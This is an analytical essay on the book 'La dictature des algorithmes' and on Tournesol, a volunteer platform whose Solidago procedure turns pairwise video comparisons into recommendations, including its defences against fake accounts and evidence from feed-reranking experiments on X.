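# The democratic alternative to today's recommendation algorithms in "La dictature des algorithmes" by Jean-Lou Fourquet and Lê Nguyên Hoang

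## The book and what it proposes

A recommendation algorithm is a program that chooses which posts or videos each user of a platform sees, and in what order. YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Facebook all use one. Because no user could look through everything on these platforms, the algorithms largely determine what people watch and read there. *La dictature des algorithmes*, by Lê Nguyên Hoang and Jean-Lou Fourquet, is a French book about these algorithms, the harm they do under their present owners, and the possibility of putting them under democratic control. Tallandier published the 368-page book on 21 March 2024, with the line "Une transition numérique démocratique est possible" ("a democratic digital transition is possible").

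Hoang is a mathematician. He graduated from the École Polytechnique, took his doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal, and then worked on the security of AI systems at MIT and at EPFL in Lausanne, according to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. He also runs Science4All, a YouTube science channel with more than 220,000 subscribers. His earlier books, listed on the SICT Doctoral School's page *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, include *The Equation of Knowledge* and *Le fabuleux chantier*, the latter co-written with the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi. Fourquet is also a science communicator.

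Hoang is also co-founder and president of Tournesol (French for "sunflower"), a non-profit with an open-source platform on which volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which deserve wide recommendation. Leading an organisation that builds a democratic algorithm gives him practical knowledge that most critics of the platforms lack, but also a stake in the book's argument for such algorithms.

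### Ranking by engagement

Commercial platforms rank content mainly by engagement, such as clicks, viewing time, comments and shares. In outline, the recommendation algorithm predicts how likely a user is to engage with each candidate post in these ways, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It then records what the user did and uses this to correct its later predictions.

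A feed can fill up with angry posts even if nobody at the company likes them, because angry posts draw comments and comments count towards the score. The usual example is Facebook's change of ranking in 2018. *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong whose author thanks Hoang for comments and contributions, describes the change using the Facebook Files, a leak of the company's internal documents. According to the post, the new ranking favoured divisive material and also affected what people said, because politicians who wanted to stay visible had a reason to take more extreme positions.

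According to the same post, YouTube estimated in 2017 that its recommendations accounted for 70% of the billion hours of video that people were watching on the site.

### The diagnosis

According to Tallandier's summary of the book, algorithms dangerous to humanity have controlled people's attention for a decade while everyone looked elsewhere. Their sole purpose is to capture as much of each person's time as possible and make the most profit from it. Tallandier blames them for isolation, compulsive use of social networks, worse mental health, mass cyberbullying, political polarisation, information warfare and calls to hatred. It also says that multinationals and authoritarian states control these algorithms and have used that control in ways that gravely weakened democracies and human rights.

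The evidence that recommendation algorithms cause these harms is stronger for some than for others. Myanmar is among the stronger cases because Amnesty International examined what Facebook's systems did there. It documented that they had failed to stop hateful messages about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and had sometimes promoted them, during a persecution that drove more than 700,000 people out of the country. The evidence is much weaker for the general decline of democracy. *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* cites reports by V-Dem and IDEA, two bodies that measure the state of democracy, and dates the downturn to around 2012, when social media use became widespread. But much else happened in those years, and the post concedes that direct causality is hard to establish.

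Polarisation raises a different difficulty, because better ranking may not remove all of it. According to a modelling paper that the LessWrong post quotes in a footnote, digital media bring people into contact with strangers far outside their local circle, which lines up many small, cross-cutting disagreements along a single partisan divide. This is nearly the reverse of the familiar account, in which the feed isolates people with those who already agree with them. If the paper is right, a ranking that favours kinder content would improve the tone of the encounters, but no ranking rule would remove the polarisation that comes from connecting everybody in the first place.

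Hoang once emphasized a different motive for digital companies than the publisher does. In an interview with the magazine *Usbek & Rica*, excerpted in the blog post *L'attention est devenue le nouveau pétrole* (2019), he said that some of these companies, such as Instagram, had no business model beyond the constant search for more users. He said their goal was no longer profit but attention. He thought the same of YouTubers, and added that he did not make his own videos for the money.

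If people and companies seek attention for its own sake, a platform funded by subscriptions or full of unpaid enthusiasts could go wrong in much the same way as one driven by profit. The remedy would then be to change what the ranking rewards, whereas a different source of revenue might be enough if profit were the only problem.

### Who decides what gets amplified

In its summary, Tallandier calls the design of more democratic algorithms an emergency and promises a path from digital dystopia to a resilient society, but it does not list the steps. The details given here come from Hoang's other work, from Tournesol, and from the LessWrong post he contributed to, so they reflect his thinking more reliably than Fourquet's and may not match what the book contains.

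The book's central idea is that the power to amplify content should pass from platform owners to citizens. At Tournesol, volunteer contributors report which videos *ought* to reach more people, and the ranking follows those reports instead of data on viewers' behaviour. This approach, called collaborative recommendation, ranks content by the considered judgements of many contributors, under published rules. Users would see first the videos that other people, on reflection, thought worth their time.

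*Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* distinguishes preference from volition to answer the objection that people already decide what gets amplified when they click, and that a panel of volunteers shouldn't overrule them. A preference is what someone reaches for in the moment, while volition is what the same person would choose with some thought. Engagement measures only preference. If people still want fast food after thinking it over, the author accepts that choice.

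I find no trick in that reply as far as it goes, but it covers less ground than the proposal does.

It justifies asking each viewer for a considered judgement about their own feed, but Tournesol needs a further argument because its contributors judge what *others* should see.

The LessWrong post also discusses "mute news", its term for important subjects that get little visibility. The author considers this neglect a deeper problem than false stories, which attract a lot of media attention. For example, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, released a report at the same time as Lionel Messi moved to the football club Paris Saint-Germain, and the author says the report got no visibility. That is surely an exaggeration, but the broader point holds. Removing falsehoods doesn't make a neglected subject more visible, and viewers can't ask for more of something they have never heard of, so someone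 has to promote it. Platforms already decide what to promote, by default and for their own ends. The democratic answer is that the public should decide instead, though whether a few volunteers can stand in for the public is a separate question.

### What becomes public

Transparency, already a theme of Hoang's 2019 interview, is here the duty of whoever runs the algorithm. Tournesol releases its platform's code as free and open-source software. In the technical paper *Tournesol* (2021), the team also explained the mathematical rule that turned contributors' comparisons into scores, partly hoping to make the project more transparent.

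Hardly any ordinary users will read the code, so they gain little directly from access to it. They benefit indirectly, because researchers and journalists can check whether the ranking does what its operators claim, and rivals can copy and change it.

Openness also helps manipulators, who can study the rule too. But secrecy has not protected the commercial platforms. The LessWrong post reports Facebook's own figure of 30 billion suppressed fake accounts, and explains that such accounts give a post a first burst of engagement, which the algorithm counts as real interest, so the post spreads to real people. Hoang has worked in AI security for years, and *Tournesol* stresses "strategyproof" learning, which means scoring rules under which contributors gain nothing by misreporting their views. Such a rule can be public without encouraging people to lie, though it does not by itself stop one person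 from posing as many people.

### How citizens take part

Citizens can take part in Tournesol in two ways. They can compare videos on several quality criteria, and the system combines their answers into a shared score for each criterion. They can also change their own recommendations by raising or lowering the importance of each criterion, even if they have never compared any videos.

Others would give individuals much more control. One commenter under the LessWrong post wants recommendation algorithms that users can edit and carry from one platform to another, so that leaving a platform is easy. Bluesky, a social network on an open technical standard, already lets people build custom feeds, though the commenter found most of them to be simple keyword searches. This approach is attractive, and it avoids the awkwardness of strangers judging what one should see. However, it does little for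 mute news, because a million people each tuning a private feed make no common decision about what deserves everyone's attention. Tournesol starts with a common judgement and then lets users adjust it to their personal taste.

Taiwan offers a third model, closer to a public consultation. After the Sunflower Student Movement of 2014, the government invested in digital tools for citizen participation. Audrey Tang, later digital minister, was a leading figure in this effort. One such tool, Pol.is, uses machine learning to map participants' opinions and identify points on which otherwise opposed groups agree. The process moves through proposal, discussion, reflection and decision.

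*Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* treats Taiwan as strong evidence that a transition to digital democracy is feasible and extremely effective, but one country is not enough to support that claim. Taiwan's democracy may have grown stronger for several reasons, including pressure from China, and a consultation that people choose to join is different from a feed they scroll through. Taiwan does support the narrower claim that software can search for agreement instead of provocation, and that a government can use such software.

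### What public bodies would do

Hoang made the case for public action early in his work. In *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health*, Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi (2020) observed that discussions of AI and health usually focus on future uses such as drug discovery or personalised medicine. They wrote that content recommendation arguably plays a far greater role already, because billions of people use it every day. Recommendation algorithms can spread sound advice as well as health scares, so on this view a health ministry has reason to care about how platforms rank posts, and not only about which ones they delete.

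Legislators have taken some steps in this direction. The LessWrong post describes the European Union's laws on data protection, digital services, digital markets and AI as the foundations of responsible use. These laws protect users' data, limit the power of large platforms and require more openness about how the algorithms work. They change little for users until someone enforces them, and one commenter describes the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which covers the duties of online platforms, as understaffed. The commenter suggests that outsiders could build tools to detect breaches automatically.

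Another commenter would settle, at a minimum, for cigarette-style warning labels on highly addictive platforms. These labels would inform parents but would not change the ranking or who controls it.

The philosopher Anne Alombert published *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a note for France's national digital council, in the same month as the book. One part is about replacing private automatic recommendation with "recommandation contributive citoyenne" (recommendation through citizens' contributions). Another is about unbundling, a legal duty on platforms to let outside services provide functions such as recommendation.

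### The part Tournesol plays

Among these proposals, Tournesol is a working model. Volunteers and researchers run it without waiting for a law or for YouTube's consent, and anyone can use its recommendations now. It also turns a political slogan into questions with definite answers, such as how to combine the views of people who disagree, or how much weight to give a newcomer's views.

Tournesol alone cannot change the feed of someone who has never heard of it. One commenter under the LessWrong post valued the project but saw it as mainly technical, and doubted that it attempted governance work at all. Another, asked why companies do not build more ethical algorithms themselves, said that more engagement means more profit, so a company grows uncomfortable as soon as a reform touches that link. If so, a better algorithm will not spread on its merits, and the plan needs the public measures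 too. But legislators would also need something to replace engagement, and Tournesol set out to supply a method for turning thousands of conflicting judgements into one ranking.

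## How Tournesol turns citizens' judgements into recommendations

Since September 2023, an open-source procedure called Solidago has turned the comparisons Tournesol's contributors make into a score for each video. In six steps, it estimates how far to trust each account, sets how much that account's vote counts for each video, calculates each contributor's own scores, puts those scores on a common scale, combines them, and converts the result into the number users see.

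### What a contributor does

A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the better one. In the version the 2021 paper *Tournesol* describes, the slider runs from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right video is far better), and 50 means that the two deserve about the same score. By default the contributor sees one criterion, "should be largely recommended". Nine others are optional: reliability, importance, power to provoke thought, clarity, accessibility to lay people, encouragement of better habits, diversity and inclusion, entertainment, and "resilience to backfiring risks", meaning the video is safe to show to all sorts of viewers. Contributors can skip any criterion and can rate their confidence from 0 to 3.

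The team hid the optional criteria at first to avoid overwhelming newcomers. It published definitions of all ten criteria but expects most people to rely on the names alone. A high score for "diversity and inclusion" therefore reflects whatever contributors take that phrase to mean.

Tournesol's browser extension shows the platform's recommendations on YouTube's home page. Contributors can also use it to compare a video they have just watched, or to save one for later. The platform records how long contributors take to answer and how they move the slider. The team hopes to use this data to distinguish considered judgements from reflexes, but in 2021 this was still a research plan.

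### Why comparisons and not stars

The team objected to asking for marks out of ten, although it would be quicker, because people use such scales differently. Rigorous viewers might mark down a good mathematics video for small slips, while easygoing viewers give full marks to a sloppy video on another subject, so the sloppy one appears more reliable. Some contributors also give only extreme marks. If all the best videos get the maximum, the marks can't be used to rank them, and a recommendation algorithm needs that ranking most of all.

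Comparing videos takes effort because the contributor must keep two in mind, but that effort may be useful. Deciding which of two good climate explainers deserves more viewers takes more thought than marking a climate-denial video as harmful.

Members of the Tournesol team have since weakened the case for using comparisons alone. In *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues built a model that learns from both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison between the video and an imaginary video of middling quality, whose position the model also learns. In simulations with a fixed amount of contributors' effort, the mixture beat either method alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the system steered comparisons towards those items. Both conditions suit a recommendation service, which could use quick ratings to sort the mass of videos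 and keep the slower comparisons for the best ones.

### Trust

Anyone can open an account, so one person could open a thousand to gain influence. This is a fake-account attack, or Sybil attack in the technical literature. As a first defence, Solidago gives more initial trust to accounts whose owners have confirmed an email address at a domain where mass-producing accounts seems difficult. Those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders qualify, but Gmail doesn't.

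This shuts out most people, so Tournesol added vouching, in which one user states that another account belongs to a real person with no other account. Solidago combines email checks and vouches into a trust score between 0 and 1, using a modified form of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by the links between them.

Each vouch has a weight of 1 divided by (5 + the number of accounts the user vouches for). Solidago multiplies this weight by 0.8 and by the voucher's own trust. If a fully trusted user vouches for one account, that account receives 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. More vouches spread the trust more thinly:

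| Accounts vouched for | Trust each receives | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.76 |

The 5 in the formula is there to encourage vouching. Without it, a second vouch would halve the amount the first friend receives, which instead drops only from 0.133 to 0.114.

In practice a newcomer may get a little less. According to *Trust propagation*, a page of Tournesol's software documentation, an account with a verified email address starts with a score of 0.8 by default and rises above that only if others vouch for it. A single vouch from someone at 0.8 is worth about 0.107.

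A theorem limits what an attacker can do with vouches. Suppose someone takes over one fully trusted account and vouches for a crowd of fakes, which then vouch for more fakes. The first layer receives at most 0.8 in total, because the weights of a user's vouches always add up to less than 1. The second layer receives at most 0.8 of that, or 0.64, the third at most 0.512, and so on. The series sums to 0.8/0.2 = 4. The total effect of a user's vouches therefore can't exceed four times that user's own trust, however many fakes the attacker creates and however they vouch for one another.

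### Voting rights

Trust alone would leave most newcomers with no say, since they have neither a recognised address nor a friend on the platform. Solidago therefore gives them a small voting right (the weight of a user's judgement in one video's score). For each video, it limits the total weight given beyond what trust justifies to 2 votes plus a tenth of the total trust of the people who compared that video.

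If 10 fully trusted users and 50 unknown ones have publicly compared a video, the unknown users share a pool of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 votes. Each of them has 0.06 of a vote, while each trusted user has 1. If 1,000 fake accounts replaced the 50 unknown users, they would still share 3 votes, or 0.003 each.

Simply reducing the influence of big players instead works badly when one person can easily create many accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) analyses online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. To restrain the rich, some count only the square root of a member's holdings, so a holder of 10,000 tokens has 100 votes. But if setting up and using an extra wallet costs one token, the same holder can split the tokens across 5,000 wallets and cast 5,000 votes. Solidago's pool doesn't grow when an attacker creates more accounts, so splitting gains the attacker nothing against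 trusted users.

The attack does reduce the influence of genuine newcomers. If the 1,000 fake accounts join the 50 real unknown users, all 1,050 share the same 3 votes, and the real users' combined share falls from 3 votes to about 0.14. The attack barely affects the insiders, but it removes most of the influence that the pool exists to give newcomers.

### From comparisons to one person's scores

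Solidago next works out how each contributor would score the videos they have compared. It converts the slider position into a number r between −1 and 1, where 1 means that video a is far better than video b. It then uses the generalised Bradley-Terry model, an extension of a 1952 method for ranking things from pairwise contests. If s(a) and s(b) are the contributor's hidden scores for the two videos, the probability of the answer r is

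P(r) ∝ f(r) × exp(r × [s(a) − s(b)])

Here f(r) describes how answers would be distributed if the two videos were equally good, and ∝ means "proportional to". Solidago takes f to be uniform, so every slider position would be equally likely in that case. The larger the gap between the scores, the more the probability shifts towards answers that favour the better video. Solidago uses this model to find the scores that best explain the contributor's answers, with a mild preference for scores near zero.

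For a single comparison one can do the calculation by hand. The two scores come out equal and opposite, and the gap d between them satisfies

d/98 + coth(d) − 1/d = r

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent and the 98 comes from the strength of the preference for zero (twice the square of 7, the default in Tournesol's *Pipeline*, which lists the settings for all six steps). A judgement of strength 5 out of 10 means r = 0.5, and the solution is d ≈ 1.7. The better video gets about +0.85 and the other −0.85. At full strength the gap is about 9.9, nearly six times as large, so a contributor who always pushes the slider to the end gets a very different set of scores from one who hesitates.

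The uniform f also fixed a fault in the 2021 system, whose formula treated a slider left in the middle (r = 0) as no answer. In the new formula, r = 0 pulls the two videos' scores together, as a contributor who thinks they are equally good would expect.

Preferring a video should also never lower its score. Many learning systems break this rule, and *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A program scores videos by a single feature, which video a has in quantity 1 and video b in quantity 2. When a user prefers a, which has less of the feature, the program lowers the feature's value, so a's own score drops too. A user who saw this would have reason to stop answering honestly. For a broad class of systems, including those that train chatbots on people's preferences, *On Monotonicity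 in AI Alignment* (2025) proves only the weaker property that a small push in favour of one item raises its score relative to the other's, even though both scores may fall.

The generalised Bradley-Terry model does guarantee the full property, but it gives a score of zero to any video that nobody has compared, however good the rest of its channel is. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues showed how to lift this restriction without losing the guarantee. In their extension, a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a correction for the video itself, so a new upload starts with its channel's score. In their simulations this improved accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. Few videos on YouTube will ever get a careful comparison, so Tournesol probably needs an extension of this kind to cover much of the site. But it would favour established channels over unknown ones,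 so adopting it would be as much a political choice as a statistical one.

### A common scale

Contributors may use the rating scale differently, so one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 10. The 2021 paper shows two contributors who rated similar videos. One kept the slider near the middle, while the other, under the name of Hoang's own channel, gave much more extreme answers. The team could not yet correct for this difference.

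Solidago's fourth step puts contributors' scores on a common scale by comparing videos that several people have scored. Suppose Ana puts a lecture 2 points above a music clip and Ben puts it 8 points above. If Ben's gaps are about four times Ana's across the videos they share, they probably differ in style, and the step shrinks his scores or stretches hers. It also shifts whole sets of scores up or down. The model centres each person's scores on zero, so if someone compares only excellent documentaries, half of them get negative scores. The step uses other people's scores for the same documentaries to correct this. By default, at most 100 sufficiently active contributors serve as the reference for everyone else.

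The step then sets zero so that about 15% of scores are negative. Setting it at the median would have rated half of all compared videos as bad, even though contributors mostly submit videos they admire.

### Combining the scores

The 2021 system combined contributors' scores with something close to a median. Each contributor pulled the shared score towards their own with a fixed force, however extreme their opinion, a principle the team called "one voter, one unit force". Another term pulled the score towards zero. Under the settings of the time, one person could move a video's score at most half a point from zero, even if they wanted it to be a thousand.

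Solidago keeps the limited force and the pull towards zero, but replaces the median with the 20% quantile, the value that a fifth of the votes fall below. This favours consensual videos, because a video must satisfy nearly everyone who judged it to rank high. Suppose that five people with equal votes judge two videos. All five give the first video a 5. Three give the second a 10, and two give it a 0. The second wins on the average (6 against 5) and on the median (10 against 5), but the first wins on the 20% quantile (5 against 0).

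I think the 20% quantile is the most consequential setting in the procedure. Engagement ranking promotes a video that thrills half its audience and enrages the other half, while the quantile gives it a low score. Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to posts, also relies on agreement across divides. But the quantile can also give a low score to an important video that a determined minority dislikes, and some true claims are unpopular with more than a fifth of the public.

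It also makes fake accounts better at burying videos than at promoting them. In the example with 10 trusted users, the unknown accounts hold 3 votes out of 13, or 23%. That is more than the 20% they need to sink a video that the trusted users love, but far less than the 80% or so they would need to lift one that the trusted users dislike. The pull towards zero would probably leave the sunk video near neutral instead of at the very low score the attackers wanted, but that is enough to keep it off the list of recommendations. The attack fails once enough trusted users support the video. With 14 of them, all in favour, the unknown accounts' share drops below 20%, and it approaches 9% on videos with very many trusted judges.

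The last step squeezes the combined scores onto a scale with a maximum of 100. Users can still change the ranking a good deal by adjusting the weights of the criteria. In May 2021, more than 50 videos had no rival that beat them on all ten criteria, and different weights could bring a different one of them to the top.

### Who sets the rules

The proofs cover what happens after someone has set the rules. In 2021 the Tournesol team managed the list of trusted email domains by hand. It published the list and its criterion for trusting a domain, which was that large numbers of fake accounts seemed sufficiently unlikely, but described no procedure for contributors to add or contest a domain.

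This matters more than the vouching theorem, which limits how much trust an account can pass on but not how many accounts can start with trust. If an attacker broke into the mail server of one trusted university and created 100 addresses, each would start at 0.8, for a total of 80 votes on any video the attacker chose. Few videos will have enough honest judges to outweigh that. The 2021 paper says that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious sources, and that the existing theorem on honest reporting didn't quite apply to Tournesol's version of the method.

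The numbers in the formulas are also rules that somebody chose, including the 20% quantile, the size of the newcomers' pool and the factor of 0.8. In 2021 the team was considering giving more votes to experts on subjects such as vaccines, and to groups underrepresented among its contributors, whom it expected to be disproportionately young, male and good with technology. The default voting step does neither, and assigns votes based only on trust and on whether the judgement is public. Either change could improve the recommendations, but it would also change the basic voting rules of a system presented as democratic. The open code lets citizens see such decisions but not vote on them.

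Tournesol lets contributors keep their comparisons private, because revealing an opinion on a political video can be dangerous, and it counts private comparisons at half weight. Anyone can download the public comparisons and recompute the scores from them. Outsiders can't do this for the private ones, so they must trust Tournesol's server for that part of the result.

Publishing more detail might expose the people the option protects. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found in *B-Privacy* that when votes have different weights, as in token-based organisations, published totals often reveal how individuals voted. If three members hold 5, 2 and 1 votes and the total in favour is 6, the members with 5 and 1 must have voted in favour. Tournesol's votes also have unequal weights. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that vote on the contents of a shared knowledge base,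 suggests a compromise in which each voter can check cryptographically that the system counted their vote correctly, but nobody else can link the vote to them. This would let private contributors to Tournesol check their own votes, but not whether the other private voters are real.

AI agents make that last worry more serious, because one person can now run many accounts that write and behave convincingly. Solidago is less exposed than a system that tries to spot fakes by their behaviour, since unknown accounts share the same small pool of influence however human they seem. Its weak points are the vouches, which a persuasive agent could obtain by befriending real contributors, and the verified accounts. A student with a genuine university address can let an agent set the slider and never watch a video. The account would still pass every check, because the checks establish only that it has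 one human owner, not that the owner made the judgements.

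## What use of the platform and experiments on other feeds show

Tournesol depends on volunteers, and its public record shows how much work they have done. A later technical paper, also titled *Tournesol*, gives rounded totals for two dates, and the averages below are based on those totals.

| | Autumn 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | over 3,000 | over 10,000 |
| Comparisons | over 50,000 | over 190,000 |
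| Videos compared | over 10,000 | over 35,000 |
| Comparisons per contributor | about 17 | about 19 |
| Comparisons involving each video | about 10 | about 11 |

The platform more than tripled in size between 2022 and 2024, but nearly all the extra contributions went to new videos, so the average video's score was based on hardly more evidence than before.

The averages also don't show how unevenly people contribute. The 2021 *Tournesol* paper found that a few contributors supplied most of the ratings, while the majority supplied very few. Comparisons are also spread unevenly across videos. For one experiment, the team wanted videos with at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 people and used 484 of them, about 1.4% of the 2024 total.

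### How few people it takes

Tournesol recommends a video only if its score reaches 20. One fully trusted contributor can move a video's score by at most 0.1 before the last step of the calculation converts it to the public scale. Two contributors can therefore raise it to 0.2 at most, which becomes 100 × 0.2/√(1 + 0.2²), or about 19.6, so a recommendation requires at least three contributors.

Many recommended videos have only a few more than that. On Lemmy, a discussion network similar to Reddit, users of the platform run a community whose page, *Tournesol (English)*, carries automated weekly posts. One post from 2024 features a video that six contributors had judged and that ranked 153rd among 11,603 English-language videos, in the top 2%. Another video reached a score of 30 with four contributors. The best-supported recommendations look sounder. A video that ranked 12th, for example,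 had 155 comparisons from 51 people.

The community's founder had made about 500 comparisons covering some 200 videos, and was the only person to have compared about half of those videos. Tournesol can't recommend those hundred or so videos, however good they are, until at least two more people compare them.

The platform's coverage of English videos is weak. In the bot's posts, the number of new English videos ranges from 6 to 29 a week, and in some weeks none had enough comparisons to qualify, so the bot offered an older one. Over the period the posts cover, the number of ranked English videos from the preceding twelve months fell from 2,231 to 1,802. About a third of all the videos compared are in English, and most of the rest are probably in French, given where the project started.

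The audience is also small. Tournesol's browser extension had 1,676 Firefox users in August 2025, 1,916 that October and 1,707 in May 2026. A third-party tracker put the Chrome version at about 3,000 users in June 2026, with no growth over the week. Together, the two versions have about 4,700 installations, equal to about 2% of the subscriber count of Hoang's own YouTube channel. Other people use the website without the extension, but there is no evidence here that the total audience is as large as that of even one popular channel.

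### Whose judgement it is

People who volunteer to rate educational videos on a site about the ethics of algorithms differ from the public in obvious ways. The team expected this from the start and still suspected large biases among its contributors in the later paper.

A self-selected group can show that people will make careful comparisons, that a computer can turn these into a ranking, and that people who disagree on much else still admire some of the same videos. But it can't show what citizens in general want, even if more volunteers of the same kind join. The 20% quantile, the rule that a video must satisfy nearly everyone who judged it, doesn't solve this problem, because it protects only minorities who take part. Even then, if a minority makes up 5% of the people judging a video, its members can all object without much effect on the score.

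Hoang answered this criticism in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. He acknowledged the problem of bias but argued that a crowd is still a sensible replacement for a system that puts engagement above nearly everything else. He also pointed out that outsiders can't audit YouTube's ranking. He considered lack of data by far the main limitation.

This is a reasonable defence when Tournesol is compared with YouTube, whose engineers are also unrepresentative and publish much less. But the case for Tournesol is that citizens should decide what gets recommended, and a few thousand enthusiasts don't represent citizens as a whole.

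Giving more votes to under-represented groups, which the team has considered, would help only partly. Suppose women were 10% of the contributors and half of the public. To give them half the influence, the platform would have to count each woman's vote nine times as heavily as each man's. Ten women among a hundred contributors would then represent half of humanity, and anyone who falsely claimed to be a woman would get nine votes instead of one. The team recognises the risk of false claims, and warns that it also applies to a statistical version it has considered, which predicts how absent people would have voted from the votes of similar contributors. A random sample of citizens, paid for their time, would avoid the worst of these problems, but a volunteer project would struggle to afford it.

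Another worry is that people in crowds copy each other. VentureBeat cites research showing that a single extra upvote on a comment can lead to many more. Tournesol hides other people's votes while a contributor compares two videos, which should help. However, the 2021 version of its extension displayed the collective score on the video's YouTube page, next to the likes, so a contributor who had just watched a video there may well have seen its score before comparing it. Recommended videos also get more viewers among Tournesol's users, and so more chances to be compared.

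It is also unclear how well contributors can judge some of the things they rate. In the 2021 data, scores for "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks" were correlated closely enough that the team called them somewhat redundant. Perhaps people who explain things clearly also tend to get them right. But a viewer who can't check a claim about vaccines may trust whoever explains it best, even when giving a considered judgement.

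### Testing Solidago

The team tested Solidago on invented users because nobody knows the correct scores for real videos. In the main simulation, 30 users judged 50 videos. Honest users had similar tastes with some individual variation, while hostile users scored everything the opposite way. The team varied the share of honest users from 1% to 100%, ran the simulation with 100 random seeds, and measured how closely Solidago's final scores tracked the true ones.

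The scores became more accurate as the share of honest users grew. With a tight limit on how far one person can move a score, the correlation with the truth stayed positive even when most users were hostile, thanks to the extra trust given to verified accounts and the vouches between users. Looser limits gave more accurate results when most users were honest. Tournesol's limit of 0.1 is the tightest of the four values tested, so it sacrifices some accuracy when most users are honest to better resist attacks.

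This is encouraging, but the simulated attack is a crude one.

An attacker who contradicts the consensus on every video is easy to outvote and has little to gain. Someone who wants to bury one documentary would do better to answer honestly about the other 49 videos and lie about that one. The attack would succeed, and the correlation across all 50 would barely change. The simulation also assumes that every user with a verified email address is honest, which excludes the case of the hacked university server. Its listed settings combine scores with a median instead of the 20% quantile, so it does not test the rule that makes burying a video easier than promoting one. The team states that it has no end-to-end security guarantee for the procedure.

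A second simulation, with 30 users and 100 videos, modelled people who compare only videos they expect to like. The final scores were less accurate as a result, most of all when the team restricted the common-scale step so tightly that it could hardly correct anything. Again, there was a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack.

The team also used real data, varying the quantile from 10% to 80% for the 484 well-judged videos and following the ranks of a sample of 100. The videos that lost most from the preference for consensus were about politics or divisive topics such as eating meat. So the setting does what its designers intended, though it could lower the rank of a careful film about meat as well as that of a rant.

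The paper reports that several active contributors welcomed Solidago as a clear improvement, but the team collected no systematic feedback. More importantly, the team had not measured whether using Tournesol changes what people watch, and called for experiments to find out. The evidence so far concerns only the scores and does not show that following them makes anyone better informed.

### Considered judgement against engagement

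Two experiments on Twitter, now X, come closer to the question of what a different ranking does to its readers.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement with what users say they want, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had put at the top of the feed and the latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

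Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selections overall, but not its political ones. Engagement is therefore a tolerable guide to what people want in general but a bad one in politics, where the stakes for democracy are higher.

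The researchers also found that a feed ranked by users' stated wishes would contain less anger and hostility, which supports the premise behind Tournesol. But such a feed may also strengthen echo chambers, because users asked for less content from the other side. Hoang's distinction between impulse and reflection doesn't solve this problem, since some people, on reflection, would rather not hear from their opponents. Tournesol's consensus rule might counteract it by rewarding videos that people with different views all rate well, provided such people rate videos on the platform.

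The study is limited because it covers one platform over a few weeks and compares posts instead of following people who used the alternative feed.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues followed 1,256 volunteers on X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The volunteers installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, while comparison groups kept their usual order.

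People who saw fewer such posts warmed to the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them cooled by about as much. The researchers compare this shift to roughly three years of change in the United States, which is a lot for ten days, but the result doesn't show whether the effect would last or keep growing.

Piccardi and colleagues' method matters to Tournesol almost as much as their result. They changed people's feeds without X's cooperation, using the same kind of tool that Tournesol uses on YouTube, and showed that ranking alone can change political feelings. But the researchers decided what to demote and used a language model to do it, so the experiment doesn't test citizens' control of the ranking. Milli and colleagues asked people about their own feeds. Neither study tested a ranking based on what volunteers think other people should see,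 which is what Tournesol offers.

Such a test looks feasible. The team could switch the extension's recommendations on for a random half of new users and compare what the two halves watch over the following months. Piccardi and colleagues detected a two-point shift with fewer people than already use the extension. The main difficulty is that people who install Tournesol already like the idea, so the experiment would need recruits from outside that group.

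### Community Notes

The closest thing to Tournesol at full scale is Community Notes on X. Anyone enrolled can write a note on a post, others rate it, and X displays the note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Selecting notes is a narrower task than ranking a feed, but what the public sees depends on the same kind of agreement.

The later *Tournesol* paper mentions two early criticisms. Insiders told *Wired* that the system was making disinformation worse, and a study by Chuai and colleagues (2023) found that introducing the notes had not reduced engagement with misinformation. Notes seemed to arrive too late, after a post had already done most of its spreading.

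Later work confirms that timing is the problem. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because so much of the spread came before the note. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of about 1.7 million notes were never published. It also found that the average wait for publication had dropped from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, which is still far too long for a rumour that peaks in an afternoon.

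Tournesol would also be slow, but this would matter less: a good lecture on immunology, for example, is as useful next month as today. The delay is a problem for neglected news, such as a new climate report, which Hoang's circle particularly wants to promote. It comes from finding enough people who have watched the video, since Solidago takes only about 40 minutes to recompute its scores.

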